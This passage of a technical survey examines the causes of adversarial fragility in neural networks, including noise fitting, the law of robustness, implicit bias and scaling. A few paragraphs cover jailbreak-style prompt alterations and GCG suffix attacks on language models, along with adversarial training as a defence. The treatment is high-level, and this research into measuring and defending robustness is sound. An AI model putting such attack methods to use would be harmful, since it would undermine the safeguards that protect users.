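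Gilmer and colleagues doubt that their theorem applies directly to real images. Their ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of MNIST digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to an error was 1.3. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away on average. A digit classifier could therefore have about the same error rate as their network and be about five times as robust. The sphere limit is so tight because a sphere extends equally in all directions, whereas MNIST images vary much more in a few directions than in the rest.

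In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of input dimension by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which reduces the number of pixels but mostly preserves the content. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions across a range of network designs, including some built for robustness.

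Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured how widely each class of images spreads through the space of possible images. Proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that classes spread fairly evenly. In these photographs, the volume each class occupied shrank exponentially as pixels were added, so the assumption fails and robust classifiers may be possible in principle. Dimension matters for real networks, but they leave open whether the data or the networks' design is the reason.

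### Large models and incomplete training

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. To classify a photograph, it turns the photograph and a short description of each class into vectors and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the photograph's. *ATAC* (2025) calls CLIP highly vulnerable to small perturbations, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) still describes it as vulnerable. Both papers propose defences that work while the model is in use.

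When CLIP classifies a standard dataset in this way, it hasn't trained on that dataset's labels, so any fragility must have a cause other than memorizing wrong ones. However, web captions also contain plenty of noise, and OpenAI trained the original CLIP models for 32 passes through the data, which gave them repeated chances to memorize unusual image-caption pairs. Fitted noise in the captions could therefore still make CLIP fragile.

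Accuracy on new images doesn't show whether an ordinary image classifier interpolated its training labels. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, classified 79.0% of images correctly without an attack and 45.9% under an attack with a budget of 0.25. The 79.0% is compatible with a perfect score on the training set. With adversarial training, the same design reached 79.3% and 73.6%, so most of the loss under attack was avoidable without lowering ordinary accuracy.

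Rice, Wong and Kolter's experiments on early stopping provide more direct evidence. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was most robust before it had fitted all its perturbed training images, and even then it misclassified 43.2% of test images under attack.

Language models provide less clear evidence. They usually train on so much text that they see most passages only a few times, and they can't predict every next word exactly because the same words often have several possible continuations. Yet people have repeatedly found altered prompts that make these models answer requests they would normally refuse. This only loosely resembles the fragility of image classifiers. Models learn to refuse in a later stage of training, on much smaller datasets that they may fit closely. The changes to the prompt are also often plainly visible, so they aren't limited to a small perturbation budget.

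A model can therefore be fragile without fitting noisy labels. Logistic regression on digits and the network trained on clean spheres are both examples, and both predict accurately when nobody attacks them. But neither shows how much fitting noisy labels adds to fragility that has other causes.

In a linear model, how much removing fitted noise reduces sensitivity depends on how large the noise's contribution is relative to that of other causes. If the two contributions to the weight vector are perpendicular, the squares of their lengths add. When the part from other causes is three times as long as the noise part, the total length is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16 times the noise part, and removing all the noise shortens it by only 5%. When the noise part is three times as long as the rest, removing it shortens the total by 68%. Sanyal and colleagues report that clean labels alone don't make a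 network robust. We would expect this if other causes dominate, but it is also compatible with a substantial contribution from noise.

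## Does adding parameters make a network more or less robust?

Hao and Zhang's theorems suggest that very large models are fragile because they have room to fit noise. An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove that a model that fits noisy data must be steep somewhere unless it has a great many parameters. Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving a natural guess based on this law, that overparameterization makes benignly overfitted models robust. But the law gives only a minimum size for a smooth fit, and doesn't imply that training a model of that size will find one.

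### The law of robustness

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a linear model it is the length of the weight vector, and for a network it is the slope at the steepest point. If the constant is 2, a perturbation of length 0.1 can shift the output by at most 0.2.

Suppose there are n training examples with inputs in d dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². The true function would have a mean squared training error of about σ². A model with an error of σ² − ε has therefore fitted some of the noise. If it has p parameters, Bubeck and Sellke prove that with high probability, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

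Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

When a model has as many parameters as examples, the bound grows like √d. To keep the bound from growing with n or d, the model needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs to fit the data.

The proof starts with a single function f with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the data are drawn. Suppose the labels are random, either +1 or −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so f can't equal both +1 and −1 often, and the rarer value has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half the training labels have that value, so the chance that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions, if we ignore logarithmic factors. It can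 therefore fit the random labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Each of the three main assumptions matters:

- The labels must be noisy. Otherwise a small, smooth model could simply equal the true function.
- The parameters must not be enormous. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail for three-layer networks without this limit.
- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which is the property that smooth functions are nearly constant on most inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have it. The theorem also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, although a mixture need not have the property itself.

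Nobody knows how well photographs satisfy the third assumption, isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it, and Peter (2026) gives the resulting bound in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* as ε√(n/p) for inputs in any bounded region. This bound has no factor of d, so it no longer gives a reason for needing far more parameters than examples.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough. Their construction stores every training input and places a smooth bump over it, whose height is that input's label. If the inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1, they are almost always more than 1 apart, so bumps of radius 1 don't interfere with one another's labels. But a new input is also almost always more than 1 from every training input, so the model outputs zero for it. The model fits every noisy label and is smooth everywhere,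 but it learns nothing that helps it predict the labels of new inputs.

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a model is fragile either, because an attacker may rarely be able to reach the places where the function is steep. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can interpolate the data while its squared gradient, averaged over inputs, is exponentially small. According to Peter, a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues avoids this problem by bounding the average distance to a classifier's decision boundary. For an interpolating classifier from a class of about e^p functions, with p at least n, that distance is at most of order p/(n√d). When p equals n, this bound matches the short distance in a random network. The distance can reach a constant once p is about n√d, so this bound requires fewer parameters than the Lipschitz law does.

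### How large is nd for real images?

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real datasets but call the comparison highly speculative. Using the number of pixels as d overstates the dimension, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The table shows how strongly nd depends on the choice of d.

| Dataset | Examples n | Dimension d | nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 | 0.9 million |
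| MNIST | 60,000 | 150 | 9 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 (all pixels) | 47 million |
| ImageNet, full collection | 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| ImageNet, full collection | 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| ImageNet, standard training set | 1.28 million | 40 | 51 million |

For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke use dimensions of 15 to 150 and predict that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. They compare this with early experiments in which Madry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different sizes. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke consider their prediction far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which gives 60,000. But the jump occurs at about three times the classical figure and less than a quarter of their lowest prediction,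 so only the slower improvement up to 3 million parameters favours the law.

Bubeck and Sellke predict that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, and they suggest that none may exist yet because current networks are too small. They get this estimate by multiplying the number of images, 14 million, by a dimension in the thousands. They also cite a study that puts ImageNet's dimension at about 40, which would lower the estimate to about 560 million parameters. By their account, existing robustly trained networks already have 100 million to a billion parameters, so the conclusion that networks are too small depends on using the larger dimension. They have a reason to choose it, since tightly clustered data behave as if they had more dimensions.

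The proven bound is also too weak to apply to MNIST. Peter's version, whose explicit constants he has not optimized, requires nε² to be at least about 23,600 for 95% confidence, so with 60,000 images ε must be at least 0.63. But ε can't exceed the noise variance, which is only about 0.08 if 2% of labels coded as ±1 are wrong. The comparison with real images therefore tests only how robustness scales with size.

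### What size permits and what ordinary training finds

A linear model has one weight per input dimension, so p equals d and the law's bound becomes (ε/σ)√n for any d. The linear interpolator in the earlier worked example has a million weights for 1,000 examples. It is heavily overparameterized by the usual definition, but its weight count is only a thousandth of nd.

The law also predicts how fragile that interpolator is. The model fits all the noise, so ε = σ² = 0.1, and the bound, ignoring constants, is σ√n = 10. In the example, the fitted noise adds a vector of length 3.2 to the weights, and the faint part of each input also has length 3.2. Rescaling those faint parts to length 1 multiplies the steepness by 3.2, which again gives 10. For linear models, Hao and Zhang's result is therefore consistent with the law and close to the least fragility it allows.

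Hao and Zhang's theorem for wide networks covers a different case, because its conditions on width and dimension make the number of parameters exceed nd by more than a factor of d. The law would allow such a network to fit the noise smoothly, but they prove that lazy training finds a solution whose adversarial risk grows without limit.

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove that whether extra parameters improve robustness can depend on the choice of model. They study ordinary training without attacks. They measure sensitivity by multiplying the length of a new input by the length of the model's gradient at that input, and they count a model as robust if this product stays bounded as the problem grows.

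They first consider random features, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the second. For many common activation functions, the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the network has. Doubling this bound takes 64 times as much data. The bound comes from fitting noise, since the first step of the proof shows that the sensitivity is at least proportional to the standard deviation of the label noise. The theorem requires n to be well below d^(3/2).

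The second model is a lazily trained two-layer network with an even activation function, which gives the same output for x and −x. Its sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), apart from a logarithmic factor, when it has at least about as many neurons as examples. This matches the law, so the network becomes robust when p is sufficiently larger than nd. The theorem allows any labels of ordinary size, including pure noise, so interpolating noise doesn't always make a lazily trained network fragile. But the theorem doesn't show that the network predicts new inputs well. It also requires the number of neurons to be at most a constant multiple of d, so the robust case needs fewer examples than input dimensions.

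Bombari and colleagues suspect that the symmetry of the activation function is essential. In their simulations with the second model, sensitivity kept falling as they added neurons with the even activation x². With tanh, which is not even, it levelled off at a value about ten times as high. The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The lack of even symmetry may also explain why Hao and Zhang's networks stay fragile at any width. A ReLU neuron computes x/2 + |x|/2, and the first term, which isn't even, makes the network behave partly like a linear model.

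A model can also avoid the law's requirement by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could make a smaller model robust, and cite Rice, Wong and Kolter's experiments on adversarially trained networks as confirmation.

### Adversarial training of random features

Adversarial training changes the effect of adding parameters, because the model no longer has to fit the original labels exactly. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derive a formula for the adversarial risk of random-feature networks trained this way. They assume that the true function is linear and that the numbers of examples, dimensions and parameters grow in proportion to one another.

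Without an attack, the risk was lowest with unlimited parameters. Under attack, extra parameters generally raised the risk. This happened even with noiseless labels. With three examples per dimension and an ℓ2 budget of up to 0.5, the network with the lowest risk under attack had more parameters than examples, but adding still more raised the risk. Fitting label noise therefore can't be the whole reason extra parameters raised the risk under attack here.

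At an attack budget of 1, no overparameterized network did better than a model that always predicts zero. An attack of that size can change the true function's output by as much as that output typically varies, so even the true function would do badly.

Hassani and Javanmard explain that a smaller model may miss some training labels but have a small Lipschitz constant, which is consistent with the law. However, the networks they study can't learn features, and Bombari and colleagues show that this restriction can itself prevent a model from becoming robust.

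### Scaling adversarially trained image models

Early experiments with networks that learn features gave mixed results. Madry and colleagues found that greater capacity improved robustness on MNIST. In 2021, Wu and colleagues found that wider networks classified ordinary inputs better, but their predictions were often less stable under perturbation, which could make them less robust overall. Comparing networks at one fixed training setting can therefore be misleading.

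Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied model size and data together. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images that resembled CIFAR-10. The networks saw almost every image only once. The loss on attacked test images closely followed

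loss = A/p^a + B/n^b + E

where E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. With good synthetic images, the best use of ten times as much computation was to increase both the parameters and the images about threefold.

More parameters made these networks more robust, but so did more data, and one could partly replace the other. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for an earlier one with 267 million. The earlier network was too large for the amount of data it had seen. According to the fitted formula, a network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation for the same result.

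The law of robustness doesn't directly explain this improvement. If d is the number of pixel values, smoothly fitting the noise in 100 million images would take about 307 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest of these networks had. A network that sees each image only once also has little opportunity to memorize the labels. Size probably helped these networks learn a better general rule.

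The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. They judged, partly from GPT-4's answers, that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. If people classified all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%.

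The benchmark therefore counts some errors that no classifier should have to avoid. The close agreement between the two figures may be partly luck. There were only three human raters, and by the formula, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used.

Larger image models cope better with damaged images even without adversarial training, but this is weak evidence that they resist deliberate attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. That average covers random perturbations, geometric masks and image corruptions, none of which is the most harmful change possible within a small budget. Random perturbations can be far less harmful than the worst ones of the same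 length, as in the linear worked example.

### Scaling language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of language models: Pythia, with up to about 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with up to about 14 billion. They fine-tuned most of the models to classify text, then attacked them by adding a short, plainly visible string of tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

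Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack called GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, one model was more vulnerable than another about a fiftieth its size. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no clear difference.

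In the same study, safety-trained chat models did become steadily more robust with size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat models and found that larger ones took more computation to attack, but their robustness didn't necessarily increase to the same degree. A larger model takes more computation to run, so each attack attempt does too, even if the model is no harder to fool. The benefit of size also depended on the type of attack.

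Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall.

Howe and colleagues also found that, for every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the earlier success rate by less than doubling their own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it.

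*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) followed up this work with a preregistered study, in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting the results. Using the same spam data and the Pythia models, it measured how much computation adversarial training needs to push the success rate of a GCG attack below 10%. The computation needed grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.55 to 0.66. A Pythia model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for its defence. Pretraining it takes ten times as much, so defence takes up a smaller share of the total as models grow. The estimate assumes that the attacker's effort stays fixed at 128 search steps.

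The type of attack used in training also mattered. In the preregistered study, no model of any size reached the 10% target after training against random tokens alone. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against strings at the end of the prompt, then tested them against strings in other positions. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the string came 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably withstood strings at the beginning.

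## Does training pick fragile two-layer networks even when robust ones exist?

A network with enough parameters may be able to fit its training data smoothly, but training may not produce that fit. Vardi and colleagues, and later papers, prove that gradient training of a two-layer network fails to produce it on some datasets, even when every label is correct.

### What gradient training converges to

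The proofs build on a theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem comes from *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* by Lyu and Li (2019) and *Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning* by Ji and Telgarsky (2020).

A network with weights θ outputs f(x; θ) on an input x, whose label y is +1 or −1. It classifies the input correctly when y·f(x; θ) is positive. The usual training objective is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x; θ))), which shrinks as y·f(x; θ) grows but never reaches zero. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every weight quadruples the output and doesn't change its sign. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights therefore always lowers the loss. As training continues, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges.

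As the weights grow, the loss comes to depend almost entirely on the examples with the smallest y·f. An example with a value of 20 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a value of 30. Training therefore works mainly on the examples that are closest to being wrong. The theorem makes this precise: the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the problem

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

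Researchers call this the maximum-margin problem, because finding the smallest weights that give every example a value of at least 1 is equivalent to fixing the size of the weights and making the lowest value as large as possible. A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point meets the first-order conditions for a solution, as a flat spot on a hillside does for a valley floor. It may not be the best solution, or even the best one nearby.

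For a two-layer network, the conditions say a lot about the weights. Each neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, a constant bⱼ that sets its threshold, and an outgoing weight vⱼ. At a KKT point,

wⱼ = vⱼ × (sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the training examples on which neuron j is active)

where each λᵢ is at least zero, and is exactly zero unless yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) equals 1. Every neuron is thus a weighted sum of training inputs, and only the examples with the smallest margin count.

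The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that training at some point classifies every training example correctly. It also describes a limit that training may approach very slowly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feature Averaging* that the gap to this limit can shrink as slowly as 1/log t after t steps. At that rate, halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, so a network trained for an ordinary length of time may still be some way from a KKT point.

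### Why a large margin can mean a short distance

For a linear classifier, small weights and robustness go together. If y(w·x) is at least 1 at every training point, each point lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a shorter w guarantees a larger distance. This is why the minimum-norm interpolator was the most robust linear fit under an ℓ2 budget. Vardi and colleagues give a simple example in which this relationship fails for networks.

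An example training set has 3,333 points in d = 10,000 dimensions, all perpendicular to one another and of length √d = 100. About half have the label +1 and the rest −1. We can compare two networks that each have one neuron per training point, with an outgoing weight equal to that point's label.

In the first network, neuron j has incoming weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Before the ReLU, its value is 2 − 1 = 1 on its own training point and −1 on every other training point, which the ReLU sets to zero. The incoming weights have length 0.02, so an attacker has to move a training point by 50 to switch off its neuron or switch on another.

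The second network uses weights xⱼ/d and no constants, and it also outputs exactly +1 or −1 at every training point. But each point lies exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons. An attacker can push a positive point slightly towards all the negative points at once, which activates some 1,667 neurons. A change of length 2.4 is enough to flip the label.

The second network is a much better solution to the maximum-margin problem because its ‖θ‖² is much smaller. If we rescale each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to minimize ‖θ‖² without changing the output, each neuron adds about 2 to ‖θ‖² in the first network and 0.02 in the second. The difference comes from the constants that serve as thresholds and protect the first network. They count towards ‖θ‖² like any other weight, and with inputs of length 100, a constant of −1 is large compared with the tiny incoming weights.

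### One direction that flips every training point

Vardi and colleagues prove two general results. The first is that a robust network exists whenever no two inputs are too similar. If the inputs have length √d and the product xᵢ·xⱼ is never more than a fraction c of d in size, a network built like the first one above fits every label and withstands any change up to

(1 − c)√d/4

In the example, this guarantees a distance of nearly 25 from the boundary, and the actual distance is 50. No classifier could do much better, because perpendicular points of length 100 are about 141 apart, so two with opposite labels can't both be more than about 71 from the boundary.

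The second result is that every KKT point is fragile, provided both labels are reasonably common and the number of training points m is at most

(d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

where p is the largest product between two different inputs, ignoring its sign. The attack direction is the label-weighted sum of the inputs, u = y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ. Subtracting a short multiple of u from any positive example flips its label, and adding the same multiple flips any negative one.

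The formula for the weights shows why u works. If a neuron's outgoing weight is positive, its incoming weights are a sum of positive examples minus a sum of negative ones. If its outgoing weight is negative, the reverse holds. Since the inputs are nearly perpendicular, u points along the incoming weights of the positive neurons and against those of the negative neurons. Subtracting a multiple of u from a positive example therefore doesn't increase the input to any positive neuron, and it increases the input to every negative neuron that plays any part in the network.

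The proof splits the attack into two stages because a negative neuron may start below its threshold, where a small increase in its input doesn't change the output. The KKT conditions limit how far below threshold any neuron can be, and in the example a change of length 0.6 brings all the negative neurons up to it. Every further step lowers the output. The output can't fall slowly, because the negative neurons must be strong enough to give the negative training examples an output of −1. Vardi and colleagues also prove that every training example has an output of exactly +1 or −1, so the attack never starts from a larger output. In the second stage, a change of 4.0 takes the output of a positive example from +1 to zero, and a change of 8.1 takes it to −1.

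| Classifier that fits all 3,333 points | Length of change that flips a training point |
|---|---|
| Constructed network with thresholds | 50 |
| Any two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point | At most about 4.6 |
| Same construction without thresholds | 2.4 |
| Linear maximum-margin classifier | 1.7 |

The last row comes from a short calculation. The linear classifier has weights u/d, which have length √(m/d), so the boundary is √(d/m) = 1.7 away from every training point. Networks at KKT points can be somewhat more robust than this, but the size of the change guaranteed to flip their output also shrinks in proportion to √(d/m) as the number of training points m grows, regardless of width.

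This result accounts for two of the facts that an explanation of adversarial examples must cover. A single pattern fools the network on every training example, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for photographs. The pattern also depends only on the training set, so it works against any two-layer network trained on that set, whatever its width or starting weights. The result does not account for transfer between networks trained on different examples, because each training set has its own pattern u.

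At CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the theorem allows at most 1,024 training points if they are exactly perpendicular, and only about eight if they lie in random directions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which are far from perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to datasets of any size where only the points with the smallest margin must meet its conditions. The extended proof covers attacks only on those points, and it's hard to know in advance how many there will be.

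They also ran experiments beyond the theorem's range. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons on random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, using as many as d^1.5 points (about 31,600 when d = 1,000). To get close to a KKT point, they kept raising the step size until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. A change much shorter than √d along the shared direction still flipped the classification of every point whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, which included at least 92% of the training points. When they varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, with as many points as dimensions, the length of the change stayed nearly the same.

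These experiments suggest that the limit on m comes from the proof technique, as Vardi and colleagues believe. But the labels were random, so nothing the networks learned could carry over to new inputs. The robust network in the theorem doesn't generalize either, because its neurons respond only near training points and it outputs zero on most new inputs. A fair test of whether training picks the worse network needs data on which both the robust and the fragile network predict well.

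### Clustered data and new inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) describe such data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. The inputs form k clusters in d dimensions, with cluster centres that have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Inputs are scattered randomly around each centre, and all inputs in a cluster share one label. A class can contain many clusters, as the class of dogs contains many breeds.

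With at least k(ln d)² training examples, enough to include every cluster, they prove three things:

- There is a two-layer ReLU network that classifies almost every new input correctly and withstands changes of length √d/8.
- Every KKT point also classifies almost every new input correctly, however wide the network.
- At every KKT point, one shared direction flips almost every new input with a change of length at most a constant times √(d/k), if both labels have a fair share of the clusters.

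The robust network has one neuron per cluster, with a threshold that keeps it at zero for inputs from other clusters. Only one neuron is active near any given input, so an attacker can exploit only that neuron. A linear classifier that sums the cluster centres, each multiplied by the sign of its label, predicts just as well on ordinary inputs. But it responds to movement along all k centres at every input, so an attacker can combine k small pushes into one large effect. Frei and colleagues show that networks at KKT points, although nonlinear, are also sensitive to all k directions.

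The attack direction is now the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres. It depends on the data distribution, not the training set, so two networks trained on entirely separate samples are vulnerable to the same perturbation. Fitted noise couldn't explain this transfer in the linear worked example, where an attack carried over only to the extent that the two training sets overlapped.

Frei and colleagues also compare the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, this classifier is accurate and withstands changes of size proportional to √d. Both classifiers fit the training labels exactly, so interpolation alone doesn't explain the network's fragility.

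The theorem allows very large training sets, which removes the main restriction in the earlier work, but its conditions on the clusters are still far from image datasets. If the scatter has variance 1 in every dimension, the largest the theorem allows, even two clusters with perpendicular centres need about 1.4 million dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem allows nine clusters with perpendicular centres if each has a radius of about 1 around a centre of length 55. √(d/k) is then about 18, a third of the length of a centre, which is not a small perturbation. The fragility becomes striking only with many clusters, and the proof then needs far more dimensions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so fragility may well extend beyond them.

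### Networks that merge sub-classes

The KKT conditions restrict a trained network but don't fully determine its weights. Li and colleagues followed gradient descent step by step on similar data. In their setup, the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, the weights start very small, and only the first layer trains. They prove that each hidden neuron ends up close to an average of cluster centres, with nearly equal weight on each, which they call feature averaging. The network learns one direction for "positive" and one for "negative", but doesn't learn to distinguish the clusters within a class.

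A change of order √(d/k) fools such a network, which agrees with Frei and colleagues' bound. The new proof covers a finite number of gradient descent steps, so it doesn't rely on the slow convergence to a KKT point. But it requires the small starting weights, while Frei and colleagues' result holds for any starting weights, provided training fits the data.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured that training leads to averages like these, and they explain how. When the weights start very small, training goes through two phases. In the first, the neurons stay small and only change direction. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards the sum of the positive examples that activate it, minus the sum of the negative examples that activate it. An ordinary ReLU neuron gives these examples equal weight, whether they lie close to its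 current direction or almost at right angles to it, so it turns towards the average of the positive clusters. In the second phase, the neurons grow and fit the labels, but by then their directions are mostly fixed.

Min and Vidal scale the data so that the cluster centres have length 1. The classifier built from the two averages withstands changes of length up to about 1/√k, while a classifier that treats each cluster separately withstands changes up to about 0.71. No classifier can do better than that, because 0.71 is about half the distance between two perpendicular centres of length 1.

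These figures give a rough idea of how much averaging over sub-classes could explain in real images. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, which is about 6% of the length of a uniformly mid-grey image. For 1/√k to be that small, k has to be about 250, so the ten classes would need some 25 sub-classes each, all nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the average image first would shorten the vectors and reduce k, but k would still be large. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks average over smaller things than whole sub-classes, such as many local patterns in an image, each of which would be robust if the network used it separately. That would supply a larger k, though their theorem doesn't cover it.

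### Changing the activation

If equal weighting causes the averaging, a neuron that favours nearby examples should avoid it. Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with

[ReLU(w·x)]^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For inputs of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron. With p = 3, an input at 60 degrees to the neuron produces a quarter of the ordinary response. During the turning phase, examples at a wide angle to the neuron now pull on it less than examples at a small angle, so a neuron that starts slightly closer to one cluster centre than to the others tends to move further towards it.

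The higher power also weakens the attack. With 100 clusters, half of them positive, and an input at a positive centre, the attack on the averaging classifier has length 0.1 and changes the input by 0.01 along each centre. These changes add up to 1 and bring that classifier's output from 1 to 0. In the classifier with p = 3 and one neuron per cluster, the input's own neuron still gives 0.99³, or 0.97, and the 50 negative neurons give 0.01³ each, a total of 0.00005. The attacker therefore gains almost nothing by spreading a change over many directions, and has to move the input most of the way towards the boundary with a single other cluster.

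Min and Vidal prove these robustness results for classifiers that they construct by hand, and it is partly conjecture that training finds those classifiers. They prove that for p = 1 a neuron already close to the average direction stays close to it, and that for p of 3 or more a neuron can't get closer to the average direction than a small fixed distance. The proof covers only the turning phase and a simplified training set of exact cluster centres. Li and colleagues say that their theorem, which concerns ordinary ReLU networks, settles the conjecture in their setting.

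Experiments support the conjecture for both activations. Min and Vidal trained networks with 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The neurons that mattered pointed along the two class averages when p = 1 and along the ten cluster centres when p = 3. The network with p = 3 withstood much larger attacks than the one with p = 1.

On real data, the cluster theory seems to explain only part of why the new activation helps. Min and Vidal trained a two-layer network to tell even digits from odd ones on MNIST, where each digit is a natural sub-class. They used ordinary starting weights and Adam, a common optimizer. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks rose with p, and accuracy on unattacked digits rose slightly. But the neurons did not learn individual digits. The hidden layer kept more distinct patterns than a ReLU network's did, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this is why robustness improved.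 The new activation also helped on the original task of naming all ten digits, which has no hidden sub-classes like those in their theory. A high p also shrinks the gradients that an attack follows, so an attack that doesn't rely on gradients is needed to check whether all of the gain is real.

In a last experiment, they sorted photographs of 256 kinds of object into ten arbitrary groups and trained two-layer classifiers on features of the photographs from a fixed, pre-trained 152-layer network. Higher powers again gave better accuracy and robustness. Only the small classifier on top used the new activation, so the result doesn't show how a deep network would behave with that activation throughout.

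### Finer labels

Labelling the sub-classes separately can also stop a network from merging them. Li and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with the same architecture and inputs as before, and the ordinary ReLU activation, learns the individual cluster centres if each cluster has its own label during training. Combining the network's outputs into the original two classes then gives a classifier that withstands input changes proportional to √d, the best possible order. They also report that finer labels improved robustness in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, even without adversarial training.

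Sanyal and colleagues had tried this on a deep network several years earlier. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes, which are grouped into 20 coarse ones. They trained one ResNet-50 on the fine labels and added up its scores within each coarse class. They trained a second directly on the coarse labels. When they attacked both on the coarse task, the network trained on fine labels had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget they tried.

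This test is useful because it uses a deep network and real photographs, neither of which the theorems cover. It also helps separate the effect of merging sub-classes from that of label noise. If a coarse label is wrong, the fine label must be wrong too, but a fine label can be wrong while the coarse one is right, as when someone confuses two kinds of tree. The fine labels therefore contain at least as many errors as the coarse ones. If memorized errors were the main cause of fragility, training on fine labels should not have made the network more robust.

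The experiment has weaknesses too. Fine labels give the network more information about every image, which could reduce its ordinary mistakes, and a network that makes fewer of those will usually have a lower adversarial error for that reason alone. Sanyal and colleagues also did not look inside the coarse network to see whether it had averaged its sub-classes.

Their own explanation is that training tends to produce simple decision boundaries, while robust boundaries are often more complicated. They construct a two-dimensional problem with clean labels in which a straight line separates the classes. Every straight line that fits the training data has some adversarial error, even at perturbation sizes where a rule based on the nearest grid point has none. In a related experiment, the classes consisted of many separate blobs in the plane. When each blob had its own label, the network learned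 a more complicated boundary that was further from the data, and adversarial training moved the boundary further still.

### Deeper networks and other optimizers

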